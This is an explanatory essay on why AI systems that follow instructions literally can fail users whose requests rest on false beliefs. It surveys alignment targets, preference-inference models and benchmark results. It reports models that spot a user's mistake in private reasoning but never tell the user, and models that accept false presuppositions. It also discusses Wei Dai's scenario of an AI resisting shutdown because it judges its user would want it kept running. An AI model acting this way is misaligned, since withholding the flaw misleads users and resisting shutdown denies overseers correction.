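# Why an AI that does exactly what a person asks can still fail that person

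## A request that rests on a false belief

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do exactly what a person asks and still fail that person if they asked only because they were mistaken about the facts or hadn't thought through the consequences. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people want, therefore distinguish between following an instruction and doing what the person would have chosen with fuller understanding. The two often lead to the same action. When they differ, a designer has to decide which one the system should follow, and following the better-informed choice requires working out a decision that nobody has made.

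Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes a thought experiment in which a man named Fred faces two boxes, A and B, exactly one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks a helper for box A. The helper wants to help and knows that Fred wants the diamond and that it is in box B.

Giving Fred box A obeys his request, and a helper could stop there. Yudkowsky thought that something had still gone wrong, and he described it in four ways. First, Fred will be disappointed when he opens box A and would have been happier opening box B. Second, if Fred gets box A, he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B, whereas he will be satisfied if he gets box B. Third, Fred wanted the box containing the diamond and named box A only because he guessed the diamond was there. Fourth, Fred would have chosen box B if he had known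 one simple fact, where the diamond was.

All four count against handing over box A, but small changes to the story show that they are distinct. Suppose the helper slips a convincing glass stone into box A. Fred opens it and is delighted, and he will feel no regret as long as no jeweller sees the stone. He still lacks the diamond he wanted, and he would still have chosen box B had he known. Regret also differs from disappointment because it is a judgement on the choice, and Fred could feel it for reasons unconnected with the boxes. He might get his diamond and wish, years later, that he had never cared about jewels.

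The complaint about purpose does not depend on predicting how Fred will feel. It concerns what he was trying to achieve when he made the request, so it would hold even if he died before opening the box. But it does require a purpose that can be stated separately from the request, and people often ask for things without having one that definite. The appeal to what Fred would have chosen does not require such a purpose. To apply it, one changes only what Fred knows and works out which box he would then pick. But this Fred does not exist, so nobody can observe his choice.

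Besides simply obeying or refusing, the helper has other options. Yudkowsky listed six: advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let Fred make his own mistake so that he learns to be careful with future boxes. Most of these can get Fred his diamond, but they treat him very differently. Advising him or opening the boxes corrects his belief and leaves the choice with him. Handing him box B goes against his literal request, though he would presumably agree once he looked inside. Burning box A removes the option he picked without telling him why. Moving the diamond gives him the box he named and the diamond he wanted, but it leaves him believing that he guessed right, so he may trust his next guess more. Letting him err looks the same to Fred as blind obedience, because he cannot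 see the helper's reason for doing it.

Yudkowsky distinguished Fred's decision from his volition. Fred's decision is to take box A, because he guesses wrongly, but his volition is to have box B. The two are so close here that people say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that they have imagined a better-informed Fred and considered what he would choose. Yudkowsky called this imagining extrapolation, and graded it by its distance from the actual decision, which he called "ground zero". Whatever the person would readily agree to once somebody explained it is only a short distance away, and that clearly includes box B.

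Yudkowsky remarked that if a genie offers three wishes, its bottle probably belongs in a locked box unless the genie attends to the wisher's volition as well as their decision. His advice to human helpers was more cautious. They should not extrapolate a person's wishes beyond what that person would readily agree to, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too inclined to meddle in others' lives for their own good. If the person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky did not think this rule was adequate for genies, because their powers make a foolish wish far more dangerous.

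### Words, beliefs and unfinished thought

Fred's trouble is easy to confuse with two others. One is a failure of wording. A host who says "clear everything off the table" before dinner wants the newspapers gone and the candles left alone. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) described an artificial agent that learned to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners by driving in endless circles instead of finishing the race, which was the intended goal. He also cited King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. Midas is a less clear example of bad wording, because he may well have meant "everything" without considering that this included his food.

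When a request rests on a false or missing belief, its words are clear and the speaker means them. *Normative extrapolated volition*, an article on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of someone who asks a friend to bring orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds only lemonade and brings it, judging that the other person would want it after seeing the shelves. The guess is reasonable, though a poor one if the juice was for a cake.

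A person can also know every relevant fact without connecting them. Someone who asks an assistant to book the cheapest flight may know that it leaves at six in the morning and that the first train reaches the airport at seven, but notice the conflict only the night before. In Yudkowsky's example, a person wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see and prefer a way that takes three ropes and a teddy bear. Further thought can reveal a better way to reach a goal, as in these cases, but it can also change the goal itself. The Alignment Forum article describes a person who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time.

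The principal is the person an AI acts for. An instruction is the request as worded, and literal instruction-following means doing what those words say, whatever the principal believed or hoped. The intention is what the principal meant by the words, given what they believed at the time. The informed preference is what the principal would choose if they knew the relevant facts. The reflective preference, or preference-on-reflection, is what they would choose if they also thought the matter through.

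The host's instruction and intention differ. Fred's instruction and intention are both for box A, but his informed preference is for box B. The traveller already has the facts, so only the reflective preference differs from the request. Writers draw these lines in slightly different places. Gabriel defined an informed preference as what a person would want if rational and informed, which includes some of the thinking as well as the facts. Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, notes on a proposed method for training AI, recorded that some readers had misunderstood what the alignment researcher Paul Christiano meant by a person's "preferences". They thought he meant what the person would say on the spot, which is the preference-as-elicited, but he usually meant the preferences the person would arrive at after a long time to think, perhaps with help from AI assistants.

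An obedient AI fails its principal mainly when the principal's request rests on false beliefs or unfinished thought. Giving Fred box A is this kind of failure, because the helper does what Fred asked. A system that misreads the host's words fails differently, because it has not done what the host asked in any sense the host would accept.

### Why a better grasp of language is not enough

Gabriel called the distance between wording and meaning the "instruction-intention gap" and thought researchers were right to try to close it. That may require a complete model of human language and of the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. But an intention can be clear and still be irrational or misinformed, and then a system that understands it will carry out the mistake more faithfully.

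Understanding Fred helps show that he really wants the diamond, but no skill in English reveals which box holds it. To give him box B, the helper has to know where the diamond is, notice that this conflicts with what Fred seems to believe, and act on the conflict. Recent experiments with language models suggest that much of the difficulty lies in that last step.

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose program stops with an error about a missing module. The user concludes that a package is missing and tells the AI agent to reinstall it. The package is already on the machine, but in a different Python environment (a separate set of installed packages) from the one running the program, so the agent can reinstall it as ordered without fixing the error. In a study of real conversations between programmers and coding agents, the same researchers classed about 47% of users'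 instructions as incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task. Agents recognised the discrepancy and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. The 47% includes both requests that left something out and requests that rested on a mistake, so it doesn't measure how many people were in Fred's position, but it suggests that flawed requests are common among programmers.

Ruan and colleagues then built 390 test cases in which the user's belief conflicts with the facts. In one condition, they asked models only for a solution. In another, they also told the models to work out the user's belief and background and use both in the solution. The added instruction improved most scores, by an average of 13 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The models evidently already had some ability to spot the mistaken belief, but didn't use it when asked only for a solution.

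Models' failure to correct a false belief is starker in medicine, because doctors learn to do it. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 questions from an online forum to which clinicians responded by correcting the patient's assumption and answering a different question. In one example, which the researchers altered for privacy, a 67-year-old woman on insulin with a red, injured toe asks how best to take out a splinter. She urgently needs someone to examine the foot. GPT-5 warned her about infection in diabetic feet and told her not to try removing the splinter if the toe was red, but then explained how to remove it.

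That pattern was typical. Across 100 of the questions, GPT-5 corrected at least one false assumption in 88% of its answers and still supplied what the patient had asked for in 73%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 60%. Sambara and colleagues then gave the models a list of the false assumptions in each question, so the models didn't have to detect them. GPT-5 still went along with the original question 60% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 33%. These are 2025 models. The test also takes the clinician's judgement as correct and does not count cases where a model redirects a patient who was right. Even so, the result with the list is hard to attribute to poor comprehension.

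Newer agents show a similar gap between noticing a mistake and pointing it out. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what programmers call the XY problem, in which a person asks about an attempted solution, X, when the real need is Y. Its example is a driver who asks how to install a louder car stereo when the engine is making a terrifying rattle. The researchers took existing tests for AI agents and added a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task. They worded it as the user's opinion ("I think the issue is in...") so that the original task and its correct answer stayed the same. Scores fell for all five models, with one small exception on one test. The largest relative drop was 46.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set of command-line tasks.

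In simulated customer-service conversations, three Gemini models identified the flaw in the customer's request, or the rule that prevented it, in their private reasoning in about 92% of runs. In 23% to 34% of those runs, depending on the model, they never told the customer. This silence explains only some of the failures. When agents went along with a wrong suggestion, the most common failure in every model was accepting it as fact without examining it.

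Models handle false beliefs a little better when they reason before answering. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries of five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article proving the claim. Models that reasoned first were 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate than the same models without reasoning, but they still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims. They agreed more often as the wording grew more insistent, so the people most attached to a false belief were the least likely to be told it was false.

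All of these experiments concern mistaken beliefs, which are much easier to test than requests a person hasn't finished thinking through. A researcher can check whether the package is on the machine, or ask a doctor about the toe. To find out what a person would ask for after another week of thought, the researcher generally has to wait a week or guess.

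## Words, intentions, choices and informed preferences: what an AI might serve

A traveller tells an AI assistant to book him the cheapest flight to Vienna for a conference in March. The organisers moved the conference to Hamburg last week, and he hasn't opened their email, but the assistant has read it in his inbox. Which flight the assistant should book depends on whether it should serve his words, his meaning, his habits, the choice he would make if he had read the email, or something that doesn't depend on his choices.

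Gabriel set out six such targets, mostly with one person and one AI in mind. He introduced each new one to fix faults in the previous one, so his objections are as important as his definitions for understanding the list.

### Six things to align with

An AI that aligns with instructions does what its principal tells it to do. If told to book the cheapest seat to Vienna, the assistant books it even if the journey includes thirty hours in an airport. Gabriel objects that even with careful wording, people can rarely specify a broad objective that captures everything they care about. The system will therefore probably pursue a proxy that only partly matches the real goal, and optimizing even an almost correct proxy can be disastrous.

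An AI that aligns with expressed intentions does what the principal means. The assistant now skips the thirty-hour stop and picks a flight that lands before the conference opens, but it still flies him to Vienna, because Vienna is what he meant. Gabriel cited the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to larger plans, which people leave partly blank and fill in later. The traveller intends to fly to Vienna because he plans to attend the conference, and the flight no longer serves that plan. The ticket is correct if his intention is only what he meant by the words, but doubtful if his intention includes the whole plan.

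Besides the risk that a person's intentions are misinformed, Gabriel saw two difficulties with following them. The person may intend harm. And a system that works faster than people can direct it will face situations nobody has formed an intention about, so it needs some other basis for deciding.

Revealed preferences, the third target, are the preferences a person's behaviour shows. They are a practical target because an AI can observe behaviour and respond to it in real time, and economists have studied for decades how to infer preferences from it. From the traveller's past bookings, the assistant might learn that he dislikes early departures and never pays for luggage, but it would learn nothing about Hamburg.

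Gabriel's technical objection is that many sets of goals would make the same behaviour optimal, so observation alone can't settle which set a person has. Behaviour also gives little evidence of what people want in emergencies and other rare situations. His philosophical objection is that it isn't obvious why revealed preferences should determine what an AI does. People choose things that harm them because they don't know the effects, are addicted, or give too little weight to the future. Some of their preferences concern how other people live, and some are malicious. People also adapt to deprivation, as the economist Amartya Sen argued, and may come to want less than they could reasonably hope for.

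The fourth target is the principal's informed preferences. An assistant that serves them would presumably book Hamburg. But the traveller may have picked this conference because his sister lives in Vienna, in which case he might keep the flight and skip the talks. The assistant can learn from the email where the conference is, but it has to guess what he would do about the change.

Gabriel made the related, more general point that an AI serving informed preferences has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences it observes, so it no longer works from observation alone. Following David Hume, he also noted that full information and good means-end reasoning are compatible with any goal, so a well-informed person may still want to hurt a rival. Some philosophers answer that reason also rules out worthless goals, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass at the cost of health and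 friendships. Gabriel thought that idea too contested to build on.

Gabriel turned instead to interests, meaning what is objectively good for a person, such as health, security, education, relationships and autonomy. An assistant with this target might notice that the traveller is exhausted and conclude that he should stay at home. Gabriel saw much in favour of this approach, because people disagree less about the core of well-being than about what reason requires, and an AI that looks after people's interests will not help them harm themselves. But stealing may be in a person's interest even when they have no right to do it. This approach also leaves open whose interests count, how to weigh them against each other, and whether the natural world has value of its own.

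The last target is values, meaning the AI does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. The assistant might then consider who is paying for the ticket, or the emissions from the flight. Gabriel thought an AI could align with people's beliefs about value without anybody first settling whether objective values exist. He favoured this option because moral principles can combine the other targets, for instance by letting people direct an AI as they like unless that harms somebody else. That leaves open which principles to use and who chooses them, and the rest of his paper is about fair ways to make that choice.

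*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) develops the distinction between preferences and values further. It argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of those things but a poor target in itself. An AI would also have to distinguish between preferring something as a good example of its kind and preferring it all things considered. The cheapest ticket to Vienna can be excellent as a ticket but of no use to the traveller. *What Do People Actually Want From AI* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, treats every judgement alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

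The traveller's request is harmless, so Gabriel's moral objections barely apply to it. The problem is that the traveller's intention differs from their informed preference. Gabriel defined both but did not describe what an AI would need to understand to get from one to the other.

### Noticing that a fact is missing

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an article on an AI alignment wiki, fills in some of those steps. It grades a future general-purpose AI by how well it models what its user wants and believes. The running example is a request to cure a patient's cancer. At the lowest level, the AI does not start out knowing that the user wants the patient to live, so the user may have to veto plans that remove the tumour and kill the patient. One level up, the AI has a general notion of human health and proposes a plan that seals the blood vessels the surgery cuts. At the fourth level, it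 has a model of human psychology and can guess that the user wants the cancer gone because they want the patient to be healthier.

The table applies all six levels to the request for Vienna. Each row shows something the assistant can do that it could not do in the row above.

| Level | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| No understanding of intentions | Offers the cheapest fare to Vienna. The traveller has to spot the thirty-hour stop himself. |
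| Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | Drops the thirty-hour stop and the flight that lands after the conference dates, because people generally mind such things. Still offers Vienna. |
| Do What You Know I Understood | Compares what he expects to happen with what it expects to happen. Reports that he expects a conference in Vienna and that there won't be one. |
| Do What I Know I Mean | Infers why he is travelling, perhaps to give a talk on the first morning, and looks for a flight that gets him there the evening before. |
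| Do What I Don't Know I Mean | Recognises that news of the move would probably change his mind about Vienna. |
| Extrapolated volition | Works out what he would request if he were as intelligent as the AI, and does that. It might book Hamburg, or no trip at all. |

The fifth level is the first at which the AI notices that knowing something more might change the person's mind. The third level would still be enough for this traveller, since he only has to read the report. But an assistant at that level can tell only that his expectations differ from its own, not which differences matter to him. It could just as well report that he expects an Airbus and will get a Boeing, and if it reports enough differences like this, he will stop reading. At the fifth level, it can connect the missing fact to his decision.

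Gabriel's list consists of aims, while most of the levels in Arbital's hierarchy are degrees of understanding, which an AI could use in different ways. An assistant that knows the traveller would change his mind might book Hamburg, tell him about the move, or book Vienna as ordered. Arbital recommends a warning at the fifth level unless people greatly trust the AI's model of them. Revealed preferences have no level of their own in the hierarchy, but they are part of the fourth, where the AI learns what people want partly from a model of how they behave.

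### What a mistaken choice says about a wish

An AI that learns from behaviour has to account for people who act on false beliefs. Suppose the traveller gets to Vienna, finds the hall empty, and spends three days in museums. A system that takes his choices at face value will infer that he likes museums and has no interest in conferences.

Researchers call the task of working back from behaviour to goals inverse reinforcement learning. The usual method assumes that the person knows the situation and picks roughly the best action, with some random error. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, dropped the assumption of knowledge. In their model a person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(α × EU). EU is the action's expected utility according to the person's own beliefs, true or false, and α sets how reliably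 the person picks the better option. The observer then applies Bayes' rule:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

Here θ covers what the person values, what they believe, how strongly they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptations, and how error-prone they are. The observer infers all of these together.

In one of their examples, a person walks through a small town to get a meal. They take a roundabout route past the Noodle Shop, which is closed, and end up at the Vegetarian Cafe. Perhaps they chose the long way to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route, or perhaps they wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. In the model, the route is good evidence that the person likes noodles if they firmly believed the Noodle Shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they didn't believe that.

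An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the person either likes noodles best or doesn't, and either thinks the shop is open or knows it is closed, with all four combinations equally likely. Someone who likes noodles best and thinks the shop is open takes the roundabout route nine times in ten. Everyone else takes it one time in ten. After seeing the person take that route, the observer should put the probability that they like noodles best and wrongly think the shop is open at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 75%. The total probability that the person likes noodles best is 83%. An observer who assumes that everybody knows about the closure would still put it at 50% after seeing the route, before the person goes on to eat at the Vegetarian Cafe.

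To compare their model with people, Evans and colleagues showed 40 participants the route past the closed Noodle Shop and asked them to explain it in their own words. The model and the participants agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation, with false beliefs and plain preferences both scoring above the avoidance of temptation. In a separate test about temptation alone, a person ate at a doughnut shop twice and at the Vegetarian Cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 participants agreed, give or take 7 points, which is hard to tell from an even split. These results are evidence that the model reasons about others somewhat as people do, but the walkers were fictional, so nobody could ask them what they had wanted.

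In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) built a case whose right answer they set themselves. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery stands in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she doesn't realise she can walk through it, so she gets her coffee at the restaurant. The researchers simulated walkers like Alice on three small maps. On one map, the walker could reach the preferred goal by an ordinary route and went there. On the other two, the walker settled for the second choice.

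A program that inferred only goals confidently but wrongly concluded that the walker preferred the place with two visits. A program that also inferred what the walker had noticed identified the preference correctly from the same three walks. Of 100 human participants, 70% also got it right, compared with 98% or 99% in easier cases where the walker's route revealed the preference.

The same researchers also gave an upper bound on how much the two approaches can differ in performance. The bound grows in proportion to the mismatch between the real situation and the person's picture of it, with a multiplier of γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest possible reward, where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. When γ is 0.9, γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, and when γ is 0.99, it is 9,900. The bound is a worst case, but it implies that in long plans a small error about what someone believes can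 produce a large error about what they want.

Gabriel's complaint was that many goals fit any given behaviour. Letting beliefs vary as well allows many more explanations. The person who travels to Vienna may want to attend the conference and not know it has moved, or may know and want to visit Vienna. Evans and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with the route past the Noodle Shop, and they kept a probability for each explanation. Separate evidence about the belief, such as an unread email that the assistant can see, helps most.

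Newer systems use such inferences. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models an assistant that tracks a person's cognitive limits and current state of mind while it helps. The assistant's reward is the person's success at the task minus a penalty for intervening. In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot watches a man named David who has a false belief about where an apple is. The robot stays silent as long as the mistake makes no difference. When David looks in the wrong place and can't find the apple, the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and gives it to him. That timing works well for an apple, but it would be too late for the traveller, whose false belief would not block him until he was standing outside an empty hall in Vienna.

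### Describing a preference or demonstrating it

A person could also explain to the AI what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares this with letting the AI infer it from the person's choices. The paper opens with another traveller, who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. He knows he hates layovers but didn't think to say so.

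Each participant in the experiment made 13 choices between pairs of gambles, with the probabilities and prizes shown, and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar problems. They could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Afterwards they made 13 new choices, without being told that these would serve as the test. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the participant's first 13 choices and another copy the written instructions, and counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted. Real money depended on the AIs' choices, so participants had a reason to write good instructions. After exclusions, 267 people remained.

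The copy given the choices correctly predicted 74% of new choices, and the copy given the instructions predicted 71%. The gap is small but statistically significant. A copy with no information about the participant predicted 65%, so the instructions added six points and the choices nine. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder problems.

Most of the difference seems to arise because people find it hard to put a preference into words. When Claude wrote the instructions itself from a participant's first 13 choices, a copy following them reached 73%. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the human ones, and used "expected value" where people wrote about the "highest chance".

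People whose choices violated the standard theory of rational choice were harder to predict, especially from their own instructions. One such violation is to prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but to prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so the theory requires the same preference in each. Each additional violation was associated with a drop in the match of 4.1 points for predictions from instructions and 2.6 points for predictions from choices.

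Results also varied widely around the average. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. Participants could not reliably tell which worked better for them. Ellis and Huang asked them which AI should decide for them, and among those for whom the two AIs differed in accuracy, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not statistically different from chance.

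The main results held up with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with one difference. When an AI had both kinds of information and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute this to the two companies' training methods, though they did not test that explanation. If they are right, a developer's training methods can determine whether an AI gives more weight to a user's words or to the user's habits, even if the developer never considered the question.

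The experiment reveals little about informed preferences. Participants saw every probability and prize, so nobody lacked information when choosing. The measure of success was the participant's own next choice, so an AI that copied someone's mistakes would have scored well. Ellis and Huang note that when choices and statements diverge for reasons such as impatience, it may be unclear which is the person's true preference. Both methods fail the man flying to Vienna because he can't describe a wish to go to Hamburg and his past bookings don't show one.

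### Two ambiguities in "what a person wants"

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano defined alignment without choosing from any such list. He called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do, and he meant this *de dicto*, not *de re*. Suppose an AI tries to buy apples for its user because it thinks the user likes them, when the user really prefers oranges. The AI is trying to do "what the user wants" de dicto, because that is its goal as it understands it, but not de re, because the user actually wants oranges and the AI is trying to buy apples. Christiano counted this AI as aligned because its motives are fine, even though it needs better information.

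The distinction separates two assistants that both book Vienna. One has not seen the organisers' email and believes the traveller wants Vienna. It is aligned in Christiano's sense and would do better with access to the inbox. The other has read the email and expects that the traveller would want to know about it, but books Vienna because he said Vienna, so extra information will not improve it. Most of the failures in the experiments with programmers and patients look more like the second assistant's, at least where the models had identified the mistake and went along with it.

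An AI aligned in this sense also tries to follow the person's wishes about how it learns what they want. Whether it should ask "apples or oranges?" depends on how much the choice matters to them, how sure the AI is of the answer, and how annoying the question would be. It can get this wrong too, for example by never interrupting to ask, even when it should.

Christiano admitted that the definition is imprecise, and that "what H wants", where H is the human, is its most problematic part. An AI sincerely trying to do what the traveller wants still has to know whether that means his preference-as-elicited, which is for Vienna, or his preference-on-reflection, which probably isn't. The two terms come from an argument in the comments under Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), where readers had taken Christiano to mean the first.

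The confusion came from the word "short-term". In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano had favoured AI systems that serve their users' "short-term instrumental preferences" over systems that pursue a distant goal. He thought such systems would be robust to certain errors, because an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was using the phrase in two senses. The user's short-term preferences seemed modest, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday, when Christiano argued that such an AI was safe, but seemed to include acquiring influence by strategies the user might never have thought of when he argued that it could compete with less scrupulous AIs.

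Another commenter, riceissa, listed six things that "short" might mean. A preference might be short because it concerns the near future, because it concerns the AI's next action rather than a goal the AI may pursue by any plan, or because the person has given it little thought. "Short" might also describe a shallow search for options, which misses the clever ones. De dicto might count as short and de re as long. Lastly, a short course of action might be one whose reasons the person can understand unaided, and a long one might be one they can evaluate only with help from AI assistants.

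Christiano replied that by "short-term" he meant only the near future and the next action. "On reflection" specifies a large amount of thought, so a preference can be both short-term and deeply considered. He thought that the depth of the search depends on how good the AI is at its job, and that the choice between de dicto and de re is a separate question that arises for any target. He did not mean either phrase to specify whether people must understand an action or only be able to evaluate it.

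For the traveller, the short-term preference-on-reflection is what he would want the assistant to do about this booking if he had the facts and plenty of time to think. It doesn't justify the assistant in rearranging his career, however good its reasons. A reader's comment, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, compares this with the chess program AlphaZero. The program's long-term preference is to win the game, and its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests immediately. Its short-term preference-on-reflection is the move it would make after an enormous search.

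Abram Demski, also an alignment researcher, objected that a preference about the near future might favor junk food. People like its taste but refuse it because of its later effects, so an AI that ignored those effects would serve it. Christiano replied that he had never meant preferences that ignore later effects. He ranks near-future events largely by what they will lead to, so someone's preference about lunch already includes concern for their health.

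Christiano did not persuade everyone that acting on users' reflective preferences would leave them content. riceissa pointed out that the whole purpose of reflection is to change one's mind, so people would disagree with their reflective selves about many things, and an AI that followed their reflective preferences would often displease them. Christiano expected this to be rare if the AI judged its own uncertainty well and understood people well enough to follow this argument. He also thought that some preferences only make sense on reflection. For example, people want to stay in control of their AI systems but may be unable to tell whether they are, so the AI should not aim to satisfy their judgment at the moment.

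Wei Dai pointed out that if an AI concludes that its user, on reflection, would want it to keep running, it will resist when the user tries to switch it off, even if its conclusion is wrong. Christiano agreed that designers might want to make an AI always accept correction, even when the user, on reflection, would prefer that it didn't.

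## Guessing or paying to check

Fred could have found his diamond by looking in the boxes, and the traveller could have opened an email. Many facts cost money to learn. Suppose a farmer can afford to drill one well, at site A or site B, and only one of them has water. A well with water is worth 1,000 to her and a dry one is worth nothing. She gives site A a 60% chance. A hydrologist could tell her for certain which site has water, but charges 450.

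If she guesses, she drills at A and can expect 0.6 × 1,000 = 600. If she hires the hydrologist, she will find the water but keep only 1,000 − 450 = 550. So she guesses and asks her AI assistant to book the drilling rig for site A.

In decision theory, her 60% is a prior, the probability she assigns before checking. The stakes are the difference in result between the right and wrong choice, here 1,000. The checking cost is the time, money or effort needed to learn what an option will lead to, here 450. The value of information is how much the answer would add to her expected result before subtracting the checking cost. A certain answer would raise her expected result from 600 to 1,000, a gain of 400, so she shouldn't check at a cost of 450.

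For any choice of this kind, an answer that is sure to be right is worth V × (1 − p), where V is the stakes and p is the probability, at least one half, that she gives to her favourite. V is multiplied by 1 − p because an answer helps only if it changes what she does. Six times in ten, she would pay 450 and the hydrologist would name site A, where she already meant to drill. If she thought the two sites equally likely, the answer would be worth 500 and she would buy it. She would also buy it at 60% if the stakes rose above 1,125.

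Economists call it rational ignorance when someone leaves a question open because finding the answer would cost more than it is worth. The farmer has not been careless, and more thought would not show her where the water is. She means exactly what she says, yet there is a 40% chance that she would prefer site B if she knew where the water is.

The calculation works only for people who know they have a question. The traveller to Vienna thought it very unlikely that the conference had moved, so he saw no value in opening the email that would have spared him a wasted trip.

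### An assistant with evidence of its own

Suppose the farmer's assistant has access to old borehole records from neighbouring land. The records point to the right site 95% of the time, whichever site that is, and their errors are independent of hers. An assistant that takes her instructions literally will ignore the records, book site A and deliver 600 on average, while one that drills wherever the records point will deliver 950.

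The assistant could also leave the decision with her and send a warning whenever the records favour B. That happens when the water is at B and the records are right (0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38), or when it is at A and they are wrong (0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03), so 41% of the time. If each warning costs her 20 to read and she always believes it, she drills where the records point and can expect 950 − 0.41 × 20, or about 942. That is only about 8 less than if the assistant acted on the records without asking. Whether an assistant may ever do that is a separate question.

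The records have to be good enough to outweigh what she already believes. Let q be the probability that they are right. By Bayes' rule, once they favour B, the probability that the water is there is

0.4q / (0.4q + 0.6(1 − q))

The probability of B is more than one half only if 0.4q is greater than 0.6(1 − q), which means q must be greater than 0.6. At 95% accuracy, the probability of B is about 93%. At 55% accuracy, it is only 45%, so the farmer should still drill at A even though the assistant has evidence for B that she lacks. The rule assumes that this evidence is independent. If her 60% came from the same borehole records, the assistant would be counting them twice.

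She also has to believe the warnings. If she ignored every one, she would end up with 592, slightly less than with a silent assistant. But the warnings would be worthwhile even if she acted on only one in ten, chosen at random, because she could then expect about 627. Low stakes are a bigger obstacle than distrust. If the water were worth less than about 23, she would lose more by reading the warnings than she gained from them, even if she believed them all.

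The farmer no longer has reason to pay the hydrologist, because an answer known to be right is worth only 73 to the farmer after the assistant gives a warning, and 34 if it stays silent. People with a good assistant have little reason to check anything, including the assistant itself.

That is harmless as long as she judges the assistant correctly. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, studied what happens when people misjudge an AI. In their model the best action is ω + θ, where ω stands for the facts of the problem and θ for the person's taste, and her loss is the square of any error. She knows her taste but not the facts. She can guess, spend attention to get a noisy signal about the facts, or delegate to an AI that knows the facts and ignores her taste. If she guesses, her average loss is the variance of ω. Her loss from delegating is θ² if the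 AI has no other bias.

People may delegate when they shouldn't because they partly project their own taste onto the AI. Suppose someone with θ = 2 loses 3 on average by guessing and finds the signal too expensive. She would lose 4 by delegating, so she should guess. But if she imagines that the AI shares half of her taste, she expects to lose only 1, and delegates. People with more unusual tastes can do better in this model because they are less likely to be tempted to delegate.

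He and colleagues tested the assumption by asking participants to make economic choices and then to predict, for a bonus, what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose for a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Individual participants' predictions also followed their own choices, and the researchers found no sign that experience with AI made the predictions more accurate. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may behave more as people expect on average. The tendency to assume that a model shares one's own tastes should be harder to remove, since people with different tastes can't all be right about the same model.

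### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide well

Companies had this problem before AI. A director who signs off a division's plan usually knows less about it than the manager who wrote it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision, and models how different people can hold them.

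In their model, a principal and an agent look at several projects that seem identical at first. At least one would do real damage, so neither wants to pick blindly. The principal's favourite would earn her B. The agent's favourite would bring him a private benefit b, such as easier work or a better career, and would earn her αB on average, where α measures how well his interests fit hers. Each of them spends effort on finding out. She learns what every project would yield with probability E, and he does with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only he is informed, she accepts his proposal, because on average it will do her some good and a blind pick might do harm. Her expected result is

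E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort

The middle term covers the cases in which she approves whatever he proposes. She could overrule him, but she has no better idea, so he has the real authority.

How hard she looks depends on how much she would gain from being informed. In the model, this gain is (1 − αe) × B, where e is the chance that the agent knows the answer. With B at 1,000 and α at 0.9, the gain is 550 if he knows the answer half the time and 145 if he knows it 95% of the time. She therefore gains less from checking a better-informed agent, as the farmer found with her hydrologist.

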